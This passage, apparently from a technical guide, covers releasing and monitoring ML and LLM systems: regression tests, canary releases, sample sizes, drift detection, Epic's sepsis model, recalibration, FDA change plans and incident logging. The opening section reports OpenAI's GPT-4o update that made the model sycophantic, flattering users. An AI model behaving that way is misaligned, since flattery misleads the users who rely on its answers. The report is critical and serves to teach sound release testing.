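Before release, OpenAI tested the update on fixed sets of questions, and the results looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gives two versions to different users and compares the results, and people seemed to like the new model. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the positive results. A larger A/B test wouldn't have helped, because people who enjoy flattery would still have rated it highly. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published by OpenAI, attributes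 the mistake to too much focus on short-term feedback.

The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night OpenAI changed the model's instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and OpenAI finished the rollout before it had watched the model's behaviour for a weekend.

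OpenAI's written principles for its models already discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) he found it concerning that OpenAI released a model whose goals differed so clearly from those the company wanted. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and allow behavioural problems to block a launch even when metrics looked good.

### A changed habit or a lost ability?

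The dispute over *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is a warning about how to test updates. The paper compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 by asking them whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

All 500 numbers in the study's test were prime. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* describes a second test with 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite", so neither version was good at the task. On this view, the study had found a change in the model's usual answer but no loss of ability.

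Chen and colleagues later tested GPT-4 on 500 primes and 500 composites, and its accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. A version that always gave the same answer would have scored 50%, not 84.0%, so the criticism may have gone slightly too far. The critics had excluded composites with small factors, which may have made their test harder.

A change in a model's behavior can be as damaging as a loss of ability. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. The study didn't check whether the code inside the marks was correct. But if the retailer's refund program couldn't read answers with those marks, refunds would stop no matter how capable the model was.

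A model's average score can also rise while some of its answers get worse. The June version of GPT-4 scored about two percentage points higher than the March version on a set of visual puzzles, but it failed some that the March version had solved.

### A release procedure

Suppose the retailer wants to move its assistant to a new model version, shorten the instructions and change how the harness trims long conversations. It could work through these steps:

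1. Fixed regression tests. The team runs the old and new versions on the same saved cases, several times each because the answers vary. The cases should include past faults and a customer who returns to a conversation after two hours. Any yes-or-no question needs examples of both answers. The team compares the versions case by case, and every report of a dangerous product has to reach staff.
2. Removal of one change at a time. The team tests the complete update, then repeats the test with each change taken out in turn.
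3. Shadow running. The new version receives copies of live requests, but customers see only the old version's answers.
4. Canary release. The new version answers 5% of customers, and the team compares them with customers who are using the old version during the same days.
5. Waiting period. The team holds the canary at 5% for a fixed time, even if the first results look good.
6. Gradual increase, with a rollback ready. The share rises in stages, and the duty manager can restore the old version at any point.

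Removing changes one at a time from the complete update can reveal problems that separate tests miss. Suppose an update introduces a new model version and shortens the instructions, but the new version needs more explicit instructions than the old one. Both changes pass when the team tests them separately, because the new version works well with the long instructions and the old version works well with the short ones. Together they cause errors, which disappear when the team removes either change. This method fails if two changes each cause the same error, because removing one leaves the other in place. If the complete update is worse than the old version and no single removal helps, the team should try removing changes in pairs.

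In shadow running, the new version mustn't reach the real payment service, or customers will get two refunds. Shadow running also can't show how a conversation with the new version would develop, because the customer's next message replies to the old version's answer. The comparison is therefore only fair for one turn at a time.

A canary group should be selected by customer, and each customer should stay on the same version throughout. If the retailer assigned each message to a version at random, one conversation could mix both versions. The group also has to include every kind of server and device that customers use. In August 2025, misrouting peaked at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests on Anthropic's API but never exceeded 0.18% on Amazon's platform, so a canary on Amazon's platform alone would have shown a much smaller problem.

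The right waiting period depends on how long a fault takes to appear. A bug like the one in Claude Code appears only after a conversation has been idle for at least an hour. A wrong promise about a return might take 30 days to surface, when the customer brings back the toaster. If the update repairs a dangerous fault, waiting leaves that fault in place longer, so the retailer can release the repair separately and quickly, and leave the shorter instructions for later.

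A rollback has to restore everything the release changed, including the instructions and the trimming rule, because an old model with new instructions is another untested combination. The team should practise and time the rollback before the release, since OpenAI's took about a day. If the provider is about to retire the old model, the retailer should also test a different fallback.

### How many cases the comparison needs

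A canary comparison can go wrong by chance in two ways. It can raise an alarm when nothing has changed, or miss a real regression. A common choice is to accept a 5% chance of a false alarm (5% significance) and an 80% chance of detecting a real change of a given size (80% power). If the old error rate is p₁ and the new one is p₂, the number of cases needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

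The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. To detect a rise in errors from 2% to 3%:

n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0291) / 0.01² ≈ 3,800

To detect a rise from 2% to 2.2%:

n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0215) / 0.002² ≈ 80,600

The second difference is a fifth as large, and the comparison needs about 21 times as many cases because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

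The retailer's canary gets 5% of its 10,000 daily conversations, or 500 a day. At that rate, the retailer would need about eight days to detect the larger rise and more than five months to detect the smaller one. Somebody also has to decide whether each answer was wrong. Checking 3,800 conversations in each group, at three minutes each, takes 380 hours and costs $11,400 at $30 an hour.

Running both versions on the same inputs requires fewer inputs. Suppose the new version gets 1.2% of all cases wrong that the old one got right, and 0.2% right that the old one got wrong, which again raises the error rate from 2% to 3%. Only cases that one version gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison, and about 1,100 inputs are enough (7.84 × 0.014 / 0.01²). This is a strong reason to use regression tests and shadow running before a canary, although neither shows how customers react.

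Canary releases are impractical for detecting changes in the rarest failures. If the assistant misses a report of a dangerous product in one conversation in 100,000, a canary would need about 2.4 million conversations per group to detect a doubling of that rate. The retailer should instead write several hundred such reports, with varied wording and spelling mistakes, and require the new version to forward every one to staff.

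A bigger sample doesn't correct a bad measure. If the team counts only complaints, a version that wrongly promises refunds may look excellent for weeks.

### Faults that averages hide

Suppose an update sends 0.8% of the retailer's requests to a badly configured server, where the error rate is 20% instead of 2%. The overall rate rises only from 2% to 2.144%. By the formula above, detecting that rise takes about 153,000 cases per group. If the team compares the bad server directly with the others, it needs only about 44. The formula is rough for such small samples, but the difference is still large. The team can make this comparison only if it records which server answered each request and thinks to compare them.

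An average error rate also hides how errors are spread among users. Suppose 1,000 people make 100 requests each, and 0.8% of all requests go wrong. If the errors are random, most people see none or one, and hardly anyone complains. If they all fall on eight people, all 100 of each person's requests go wrong. Anthropic's errors were partly concentrated in this way because its routing was "sticky". A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in that period had at least one misrouted message, and some were affected much more. This helps to explain why some users were furious while others noticed nothing wrong.

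The retailer should therefore count both the bad answers and the customers who received three or more of them. It should also break the results down by server, device, software version, topic and conversation length, and look separately at customers who return after a long break.

Every extra comparison adds a chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent groups tested at 5% significance, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look worse even if nothing has changed. When a group looks worse, the team can pause the release and retest it on new cases. A chance result will usually disappear in the second test, but a real fault, such as a misconfigured server, will keep producing bad answers.

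## Measuring drift and deciding what to do about it

Errors can also increase without a new release. Suppose a retailer's fraud model estimates the probability that each order is fraudulent and blocks the riskiest orders. The model may stay the same for a year while customers, prices and criminals change.

### Three kinds of drift

X stands for a model's inputs, such as an order's size and delivery address, and Y for the correct answer, here "fraud" or "honest". P(X) describes how often each kind of input occurs, P(Y) how often each answer is correct, and P(Y|X) how likely each answer is to be correct for a given input.

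- Data drift is a change in P(X). The retailer starts advertising to students, and small late-night orders become common, but an order of any given kind is as risky as before.
- Label drift is a change in P(Y). Twice as many criminals try stolen cards, using the same methods, and the share of fraudulent orders rises from 1% to 2%.
- Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X). Criminals start sending goods to addresses near the cardholder's home, so a nearby address no longer suggests that an order is safe.

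These kinds overlap, because Bayes' theorem connects the quantities:

P(Y|X) = P(X|Y) × P(Y) / P(X)

When fraud doubles in the second example, any given order also becomes more likely to be fraudulent. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, call every change in P(Y|X) "real" drift and a change in P(X) alone "virtual" drift. Recognising label drift is still useful because a simple correction can sometimes repair it.

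A broken data feed, such as the switch from dollars to cents described earlier, can look like data drift, so the team should check the feed before looking for a change in customers.

### Sudden, gradual and seasonal change

Drift can happen overnight, as when criminals get hold of a new batch of stolen cards, or over years, as shoppers move from computers to phones. It can also recur every year. In December many honest customers send gifts to addresses they have never used before, which is a common sign of fraud at other times of year. A retailer should therefore compare December with the previous December as well as with November.

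Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, measured how models' errors change with time after training. They tested four standard types of model on 32 datasets covering weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices. For each of the 128 combinations, they ran 20,000 simulated deployments. In each, they trained a model on one year of data and tested it on data from a randomly chosen later date. They divided the model's squared error on the later data by its error at the time of training.

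Quality fell over time in 91% of the combinations. Some models got worse slowly, while others did well for a long time and then suddenly got worse. In some, the typical error stayed reasonable but the worst errors grew. Models that predicted waits of under an hour also had yearly cycles in their errors. A neural network trained on three months of weather data had stronger seasonal errors than one trained on a full year.

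The 91% includes mild declines as well as severe ones, so it doesn't measure how often ageing does serious harm. The study also covers only models that predict a number. Vela and colleagues go too far when they argue that ageing is a separate phenomenon from drift. Part of their argument is that one type of model could fail on a dataset while another stayed accurate, but drift can also cause this, because some models will depend more than others on whatever relation has changed. They excluded datasets with abrupt changes in the quantity to be predicted, but P(Y|X) can change without any such jump. Their result is better evidence that a change in the data doesn't by itself prove that a particular model has got worse.

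A language model with fixed weights can also become outdated. Concept drift occurs when the retailer shortens its return period, because the same question now has a different correct answer. Data drift occurs when customers start asking about a kettle released after the model was trained. The retailer could keep a list of questions whose answers have changed, with the date of each change, and test the model on them every month. An answer that was correct only before the change would show that the model's knowledge is outdated.

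### Waiting for the correct answers

The most direct measure of drift is accuracy against ground truth, but ground truth often arrives late. The retailer learns of most fraud when a cardholder disputes a payment. Suppose half of all disputes arrive within 30 days of the order and nearly all within 90. If 1% of orders are fraudulent, the recorded rate after 30 days will be only 0.5%, and an analyst might wrongly report that fraud has halved. The team can avoid this by comparing orders of the same age, such as May's orders after 30 days with April's after 30 days.

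Late labels can delay the detection of concept drift. In Oda (2026), *What Changed?*, a detector found the drift about 1,300 records after it began. When the labels arrived 1,000 records late, detection took 2,300 records, and when they arrived 2,000 records late, it took 3,300. Late labels didn't affect how quickly the method detected changes in the inputs, because that part of it didn't use labels.

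### Comparing the inputs

Input statistics are attractive because the team can calculate them the same day. The population stability index (PSI) sorts values into bins and compares the share in each bin now with the share in a reference period:

PSI = sum over bins of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose small, medium and large orders made up 50%, 30% and 20% of the total last year and make up 40%, 30% and 30% now.

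| Order size | Old share | New share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 × ln(0.80) = 0.022 |
| Medium | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Large | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 × ln(1.50) = 0.041 |

The total is about 0.063, below the usual alarm level of 0.1. But that level does not account for how a change affects the business. Large orders have increased from a fifth of all orders to nearly a third, and if staff check every large order, their work has grown by half.

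A team can also calculate PSI for the model's scores, as AI Singapore's *How to Spot and Prevent Model Drift Before it Impacts Your Business* (2025) does with a simulated fraud model. This gives most weight to the inputs that affect the output, but changes that push the scores in opposite directions can cancel out.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test doesn't need bins. It compares the share of old orders at or below each possible order value with the share of new ones, and takes the largest gap. It then calculates how likely a gap at least that large would be by chance.

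For text and images, a separate model first turns each item into a list of numbers that represents its content. One test, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), measures how far apart the old and new lists are as groups. Another trains a classifier to tell old items from new ones. If the classifier does no better than guessing, the test has found no difference. Oda points out that the team has to remove anything that only records time, because a classifier given order numbers could separate any two weeks perfectly.

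### False alarms from small and large samples

Small samples can produce a high PSI even when nothing has changed. With ten bins and 50 orders, each bin should hold five orders, but chance might put two in one and nine in another. If the reference sample is large, the average PSI from chance alone is roughly (number of bins − 1) / sample size, or 9/50 = 0.18 here.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, tested this on census records with 14 features. He drew a batch from the same data every day for 30 days, so any alarm was false, and repeated the process five times. With 50 records a day, PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days, even at a limit of 0.2. It raised alarms on an average of 29 days with 100 records a day, 1.6 days with 200, and none with 300. The KS test averaged less than one false alarm in 30 days at every batch size.

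Singh also altered people's ages in the data to see which tests would detect the change. The KS test detected drift on up to 90% of the days when it was present. MMD with its default settings detected almost none, so its low false-alarm rate was little use. Singh recommends a correction for testing many features at once and writes that it greatly reduced false alarms, but the false-alarm counts in his detailed results are identical with and without it. The experiment used a single dataset and no batch larger than 500.

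Large samples cause the opposite problem with significance tests. For two samples of n orders each, the KS test at the 5% level reports a difference when the largest gap exceeds about

1.36 × √(2/n)

That is 19 percentage points for 100 orders, 6 points for 1,000 and 0.2 points for a million. With a million orders, raising every price by 1% could trigger an alarm. The difference would be real, but it would probably not affect which orders are fraudulent. A retailer with that much data should set the smallest gap that matters, for example by replaying past months in which the model worked well and choosing a limit above their normal variation.

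Alarms on several drifting features may also have one cause. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, a study of a risk score used across the US Veterans Health Administration, notes that a change in how often patients seek care may alter their access to laboratory tests, and therefore the test values.

### When the inputs stay the same

A PSI of zero doesn't mean the model still works. Suppose the retailer's model flags every large order and no others. In June, criminals switch from large orders to small ones. The model now misses their fraud, but the PSI stays at zero if the overall mix of orders doesn't change.

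| Order size | Orders each month | Fraudulent in May | Fraudulent in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5,000 | 10 | 180 |
| Medium | 3,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Large | 2,000 | 180 | 10 |

The mix of order sizes is identical, so PSI is exactly zero. The total number of frauds is also the same. But the model's accuracy falls from 81.6% to 78.2%, and the share of fraud it catches falls from 90% to 5%. Accuracy falls much less because most orders are legitimate, so the team should also track the share of fraud caught.

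Some tools estimate accuracy without labels, using the model's own probabilities. If a model gives 100 orders a 9% chance of fraud each, the tool estimates that nine are fraudulent. This works only if P(Y|X) hasn't changed, the probabilities were accurate to begin with, and the new orders resemble the ones used to check them. In June, the orders and scores would look the same as in May, so the tool would calculate that the model was still catching 90% of the fraud.

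The method can be useful when only the mix of inputs has changed. *A Representation Learning Approach to Feature Drift Detection in Wireless Networks* (2025) reports that the D3Bench benchmark compared three open-source drift tools and found that NannyML was the best at identifying when a shift happened and judging its effect on accuracy, while Evidently AI was better at general detection. Even with these tools, labels are still needed when the meaning of the inputs may have changed.

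### Which detector is best?

Many detectors track a model's errors over time and raise an alarm when they increase. Iovine and colleagues compared ten of them on 16 datasets, using each detector's default settings to imitate a deployment without extensive tuning. No detector was best on every measure. ADWIN, which adjusts how much recent data it considers, detected the most real changes but raised more false alarms than some others. DDM and Page-Hinkley raised fewer false alarms but reacted more slowly. Most detectors performed poorly on gradual drift.

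The result also depends on the model whose errors the detector monitors. On one data stream, DDM had the best combined score of three detectors when it monitored one simple model, and by far the worst when it monitored another. A published ranking is therefore a poor reason to choose a detector. The retailer would do better to test detectors by replaying its own records, including those from a past change it already understands.

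Oda's experiments suggest that one detector may not be enough. A detector that monitored only inputs missed every concept change in the simulated data. Detectors that monitored errors sometimes raised an alarm when only the inputs had changed, which might lead a team to retrain a model that was still correct. Oda's own method measures the two kinds of change separately. In 40 simulated runs, it had no false alarms and identified the right kind of change every time, but with so few runs the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%. The method was also much slower than a rival to detect sharp changes, needing 500 to 1,650 records where the rival sometimes needed fewer than 60. Most of the data was artificial, and the method's inventor ran the comparison.

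Distinguishing harmless input changes from concept changes saved work in these tests. Retraining after a harmless change used 2,000 labelled records and raised accuracy only from 89.4% to 89.6%, while retraining after one concept change raised it from 60.4% to 86.2%.

Monitoring inputs can still be worthwhile when accuracy looks fine. The training chapter *Deployment and Monitoring of AI systems* cites a 2024 medical study in which a drift detector caught a shift caused by COVID-19 that did not show up in overall accuracy. Whether that counts as a success depends on whether the shift would have harmed anyone, but a hospital would probably want to know that its patients had changed.

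### Epic's sepsis model

Poor performance after deployment is easy to mistake for drift. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used proprietary sepsis prediction model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that the model raised alerts for 18% of patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. The model's AUROC for telling patients with sepsis from those without was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

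This was substantially worse than Epic's own figures, more likely because the model transferred badly to a new place than because it drifted. To show drift, the researchers would have needed an earlier period at the same hospitals in which the model did better. Part of the gap also came from different definitions of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition based on billing codes. A later comparison, which the university describes in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

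The arrival of COVID-19 gives better evidence of change over time. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) followed the same model before and after each hospital system's first case. From three weeks before that case to three weeks after it, the share of patients with an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. The hospitals had 35% fewer patients but 43% more alerts. Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

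The patients had certainly changed, since hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker. We can't tell whether the model had also become less accurate, because the study counted alerts without checking whether they were correct. Many of the extra alerts may have been. But the hospital could act without knowing this, because nurses had more alerts than they could use, and the procedures that followed an alert were designed for bacterial infections.

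Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, each of which had first adjusted it with local data. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same visits. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

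The score threshold needed to catch that 60% was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more patients. These differences are between sites, though, and the study doesn't follow any site long enough to show whether the new version's performance declines less over time than the old version's.

### Scores that rank well but run too high

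Studies that follow clinical models over time often find that a model's ranking of patients by risk stays accurate longer than its predicted probabilities do. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* applied a model of severe tooth loss, trained on US survey data from 2016, to later surveys up to 2024. AUROC, which measures ranking, fell only from 0.864 to 0.850, so a team that monitored only AUROC would have seen little sign of a problem. But the number of actual cases fell from 101% of the number predicted to 79%, which means that by 2024 the model was predicting about 27% too many cases.

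A Polish study of deaths in intensive care between 2010 and 2020, *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, separates "level drift", in which predicted risks are all too high or all too low, from "structural drift", in which the importance of individual factors changes. Even after adjustment, the association with death differed between periods for 15 of 37 factors. The model as a whole showed only level drift, because these changes partly cancelled out. This is a good reason not to retrain a model just because a few associations have changed.

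Drift can worsen a model's ranking of cases, and even moderate drift can matter to patients. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model, trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010, on patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients, of whom 11 had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had in the earlier period.

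The review *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* found that few studies followed a clinical model for more than a year, so this evidence doesn't show how long a typical model lasts. Worsening calibration over one to three years seemed common, though in one study calibration stayed stable for about three years.

### Choosing a response

The right response depends on what has changed and on how many reliable labels the team has.

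| What the team finds | Response | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs are wrong | Repair the data | Convert cents back to dollars |
| The probabilities are right, but the costs have changed | Reset the threshold | Block fewer orders when staff have time to check them |
| The ranking is good, but the probabilities are too high or low | Recalibrate | Raise every score after fraud doubles |
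| The inputs now mean something different | Retrain | Teach the model about fraud in small orders |
| The model fails for one group | Narrow its use | Send orders from a new country to staff |
| Nobody can show that it is safe enough to use | Withdraw it | Return to simple rules and staff checks |

Recalibration changes the probabilities without changing the rest of the model. If p is a probability, the odds are p / (1 − p). A common method is

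new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

The number a moves every prediction up or down, and b makes predictions more or less extreme. Suppose fraud doubles from 1% to 2% of orders while criminals use the same methods. Then b is 1 and a is about 0.70, which multiplies the odds of fraud by 2.02. An order that scored 20% should now score about 34%. If the retailer blocks orders above 30%, it would now block this one.

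Lowering the threshold from 30% to 17.5% would block exactly the same orders. That is enough if blocking is the only use of the score. If the finance team also uses the score to forecast losses, the forecast will stay too low until somebody recalibrates the score.

Recalibration needs far less data than retraining. About 100 confirmed frauds would be enough to estimate the new fraud rate to within roughly 20%. Recalibration can also help when a model is moved to a new site. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* adjusted only the intercept, a, when moving a model for a childhood heart complication from one Chinese hospital to another, because the complication affected 2.4% of patients at the first and 9.7% at the second. But no choice of a and b would have helped the retailer in June, when small orders became riskier than large ones, because recalibration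 with a positive b can't change the order of the scores.

It therefore makes sense to try the smaller repair first when the ranking still works. *Emerging technologies for early risk stratification and precision management* recommends this for models of diabetic kidney disease, adjusting a and b first and partially or fully retraining the model only if that isn't enough.

Retraining is hard to time. After a sudden change in what customers buy, a retailer has only a few weeks of relevant data, because older data no longer reflects demand. Waiting provides more data, but the model keeps making mistakes in the meantime. If the change is temporary, such as panic buying before a storm, the retrained model may be wrong again by the time it is ready. Using the model for fewer decisions is often the best option while waiting.

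Retraining can also change how a model treats different groups of people. When Vela and colleagues retrained a model of hospital waiting times on successive three-month periods, a patient's age or sex sometimes raised the predicted wait, sometimes lowered it and sometimes had no effect. A retrained model is a new release, so it needs the same tests, canary release and rollback plan as any other, with test results reported separately for the groups it affects.

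### When the model shapes its own labels

Retraining relies on the new labels being true, but a model in use can affect them. Suppose the fraud model blocks 1,000 orders a month, of which 400 are fraudulent and 600 come from honest customers. The retailer doesn't know which are which, because a blocked order never leads to a disputed payment. The retailer has three obvious ways to label the blocked orders for retraining, and each causes problems.

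If it labels all 1,000 as fraud, the new model learns to treat the 600 honest customers as fraudulent, and the old model appears to have been right every time. If it labels them all honest because nobody disputed a payment, the new model learns that the 400 fraudulent orders were safe and starts approving others like them. Leaving them out avoids false labels, but the new training data then contains few of the most suspicious orders, so the model learns little about them.

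More data won't solve this, because every month adds another 1,000 blocked orders with the same problem. The retailer needs to find out which orders in a random sample of them are fraudulent. It could approve a random 5% of the blocked orders (50 a month) and wait for disputes. About 20 would be fraudulent, and at $60 each this would cost $1,200. Each of the 50 should count 20 times in training, because it stands for 20 blocked orders. A cheaper method is to have staff investigate a random sample before shipping anything, if they can reliably identify fraud.

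The problem is harder for hospitals, since they can't ignore a random share of sepsis alerts to see who becomes ill. The 2026 test of the second version of Epic's model counted a patient as having sepsis only if the patient showed signs of organ failure and doctors had taken a culture and given antibiotics. An alert might prompt a doctor to order both, which would make the patient more likely to count as a sepsis case and the alert more likely to count as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy. They found that recorded sepsis rates stayed close to earlier ones, which is somewhat reassuring, but all four health systems had already been using alerts from the first version, so the earlier rates were subject to the same influence.

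Labels can also wrongly record a correct alert as a false alarm, because the alert led to early treatment that prevented organ failure. A model retrained on enough such records would learn to associate the warning signs with low risk, and might stop raising the alerts that had kept patients well. Before retraining, a hospital should at least record who received each alert and what staff did next, and have doctors review a sample of cases without seeing the model's score.

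### Change control plans for medical devices

In the United States, a manufacturer that retrains an AI medical device may need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling the changed version. This requirement protects patients from untested changes, but it can leave an outdated model in use while the manufacturer prepares an application.

A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review certain changes to a device in advance. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application for the device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the device with the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time, provided it follows the plan.

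For example, the maker of a device that looks for tumours in chest X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan could require the new version to find at least as many tumours as the old one, with no more false alarms, on images that doctors have labelled without seeing either version's output. The plan wouldn't allow the maker to offer the device for children, because that would be a new use.

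Such a plan works best for drift that the manufacturer can foresee. It would have helped little in the first weeks of COVID-19, when nobody had the labelled cases needed to test a new version. A plan that allows retraining on labels from ordinary use could also permit the feedback problem described above, unless it restricts where the labels come from.

A plan also needs a way to detect when the device's performance gets worse. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA asked how manufacturers, hospitals and others measure the performance of AI devices in use. It noted that many devices are evaluated mainly with retrospective tests or fixed benchmarks, which aren't designed to predict how a device will behave in changing conditions. It asked for methods already in large-scale clinical use.

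The document was for discussion and proposed no rules. In it, the FDA asked, among other things, what should trigger a closer investigation, how to respond when performance falls, and how the behaviour of doctors and other users changes a device's performance over time. According to the law firm Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, the agency had moved from an early idea for a separate route for adaptive algorithms towards supervising devices throughout their lives.

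## Detecting failures in live use

A retailer can retrain, restrict or withdraw a failing model only after somebody notices the failure. To find the cause, engineers also need a record of what the system did at the time.

### What to record for each decision

Take the recalled kettle from the first worked example. Three weeks after the assistant said it was safe, a customer with a burned hand complains. An engineer would need these records, joined by one conversation number:

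| Record | In the kettle case | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The photograph and the question | Whether the picture was clear |
| Versions | Both models, the instructions and the harness | Whether the trouble began with a release |
| Retrieved material | The recall list that reached the language model | Whether the model contradicted its sources |
| Tool calls | The search by serial number, and its timeout | Whether the lookup worked |
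| Output | The wrong product label and the reassurance | What the customer read |
| Human response | Whether staff saw or changed the answer | Whether a review failed |
| Outcome | The burn | Whether the answer did harm |

An agent's log should also include its permissions at the time. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review of 90 studies, includes permissions among the types of information it uses to compare logging methods. It warns that even a detailed log may not be sufficient evidence. In the kettle example, the harness turned a timeout into an empty list, so a log of what the language model received would show a normal search that found no recalls. The review also warns that records in the same format can mean different things. One program might write "success" when it requests a refund and another when the money arrives.

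A model's name doesn't reliably identify its version, because a provider can change what the name refers to. The test software in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) therefore logs both the model it requested and the model the provider reports. It also saves the full context sent before each model call. The retailer should save this context too, since its harness may have cut off the relevant part of a policy.

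*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log an agent's reasoning, including the plans it rejected, and that deployers make logs tamper-evident, so that any change to an entry leaves a trace. The agent should not have permission to edit or delete its logs. Recorded reasoning can suggest where to look for the cause of a failure, but the cause it gives may be wrong.

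### Records and privacy

A complete log contains customers' addresses, complaints and sometimes details of their health. Removing names doesn't fully protect their privacy. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and details of an agent's activity could still help someone identify its user.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a compromise on what to record in a platform where agents run scientific workflows. The platform always records usage data, such as the model, the number of tokens and the length of each tool call. It keeps the text of prompts and responses and the details of tool calls only for users who opt in, and they can change that choice later.

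Letting engineers read conversations only from customers who opt in protects users but makes rare faults harder to study. A fault in one conversation in 10,000 would occur about once a day at the retailer. If 10% of customers opted in, engineers could read an example only about once every ten days. Customers who opt in may also ask different questions from those who don't, so their failure rate may not apply to everyone.

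Where the law allows it, the retailer could instead keep all conversations for a limited time and restrict who can read them. It would have to keep them for longer than the slowest signal of failure takes to arrive. Customers have 30 days to return a toaster, and nearly all card disputes arrive within 90 days. If the retailer deleted conversations after 30 days, it could lose the evidence of a false promise just as the customer came back to rely on that promise. Keeping them for 120 days would cover both returns and disputes. Staff could replace names with codes in the meantime, and save a conversation for longer if it led to a complaint.

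### Which signal reveals which failure

| Signal | What it reveals | What it often misses | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service measures, such as errors and response times | Crashes, timeouts, overloaded servers | Fluent false answers | Minutes |
| Automatic checks on output | Broken formats, refunds that don't match the charge | Anything without a rule | Seconds |
| Audits, in which people check a sample | False answers, misread inputs | Rare failures | Days |
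| Complaints | Harm that customers notice | Errors in the customer's favour | Hours to weeks |
| Overrides, in which staff reverse a decision | Decisions that staff recognise as wrong | Errors that staff approve by habit | Hours to days |
| Downstream losses, such as disputed payments | Drift, fraud, wrong refunds | The cause | Weeks to months |

The dish-brush fault, in which the harness read cents as dollars, would not show up in service measures because every request succeeded, and few customers would complain about being overpaid. If the harness had instead read dollars as cents, customers would have received too little, and complaints would probably have started the same day.

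Overrides are harder to interpret. If staff reverse 1% of the assistant's refund decisions, the other 99% may be right, or staff may not be reading them. An audit can help show which is true. If careful reviewers find that 5% of the assistant's decisions were wrong, staff missed at least four-fifths of the errors.

### How Microsoft found its incidents

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examines how Microsoft found and repaired failures in services such as Azure OpenAI, which gives businesses access to GPT models. It compares incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 with an equal number from Microsoft's other cloud services.

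| | Generative AI services | Other services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people found | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| False alarms among people's reports | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| Mean time to mitigate | 1.12 units | 0.65 units |

Mitigation took about 72% longer for the AI services. Microsoft doesn't disclose the real times, so the units are useful only for comparison. The people who found incidents included engineers and customers.

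The gap may have as much to do with how new the AI services were as with AI itself. Of these services, 45.9% were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service. The AI services had about 26 different monitors for every 100 incidents that monitors reported, compared with 74 for the other services.

The researchers then examined a smaller set of serious incidents with detailed explanations:

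| | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Symptoms | Degraded performance 49.8%, failed deployment 35.7%, invalid output 14.5% |
| Root causes | Infrastructure 27.2%, configuration 24.5%, code bugs 21.5%, customers' usage 14.1%, operators' errors 12.7% |
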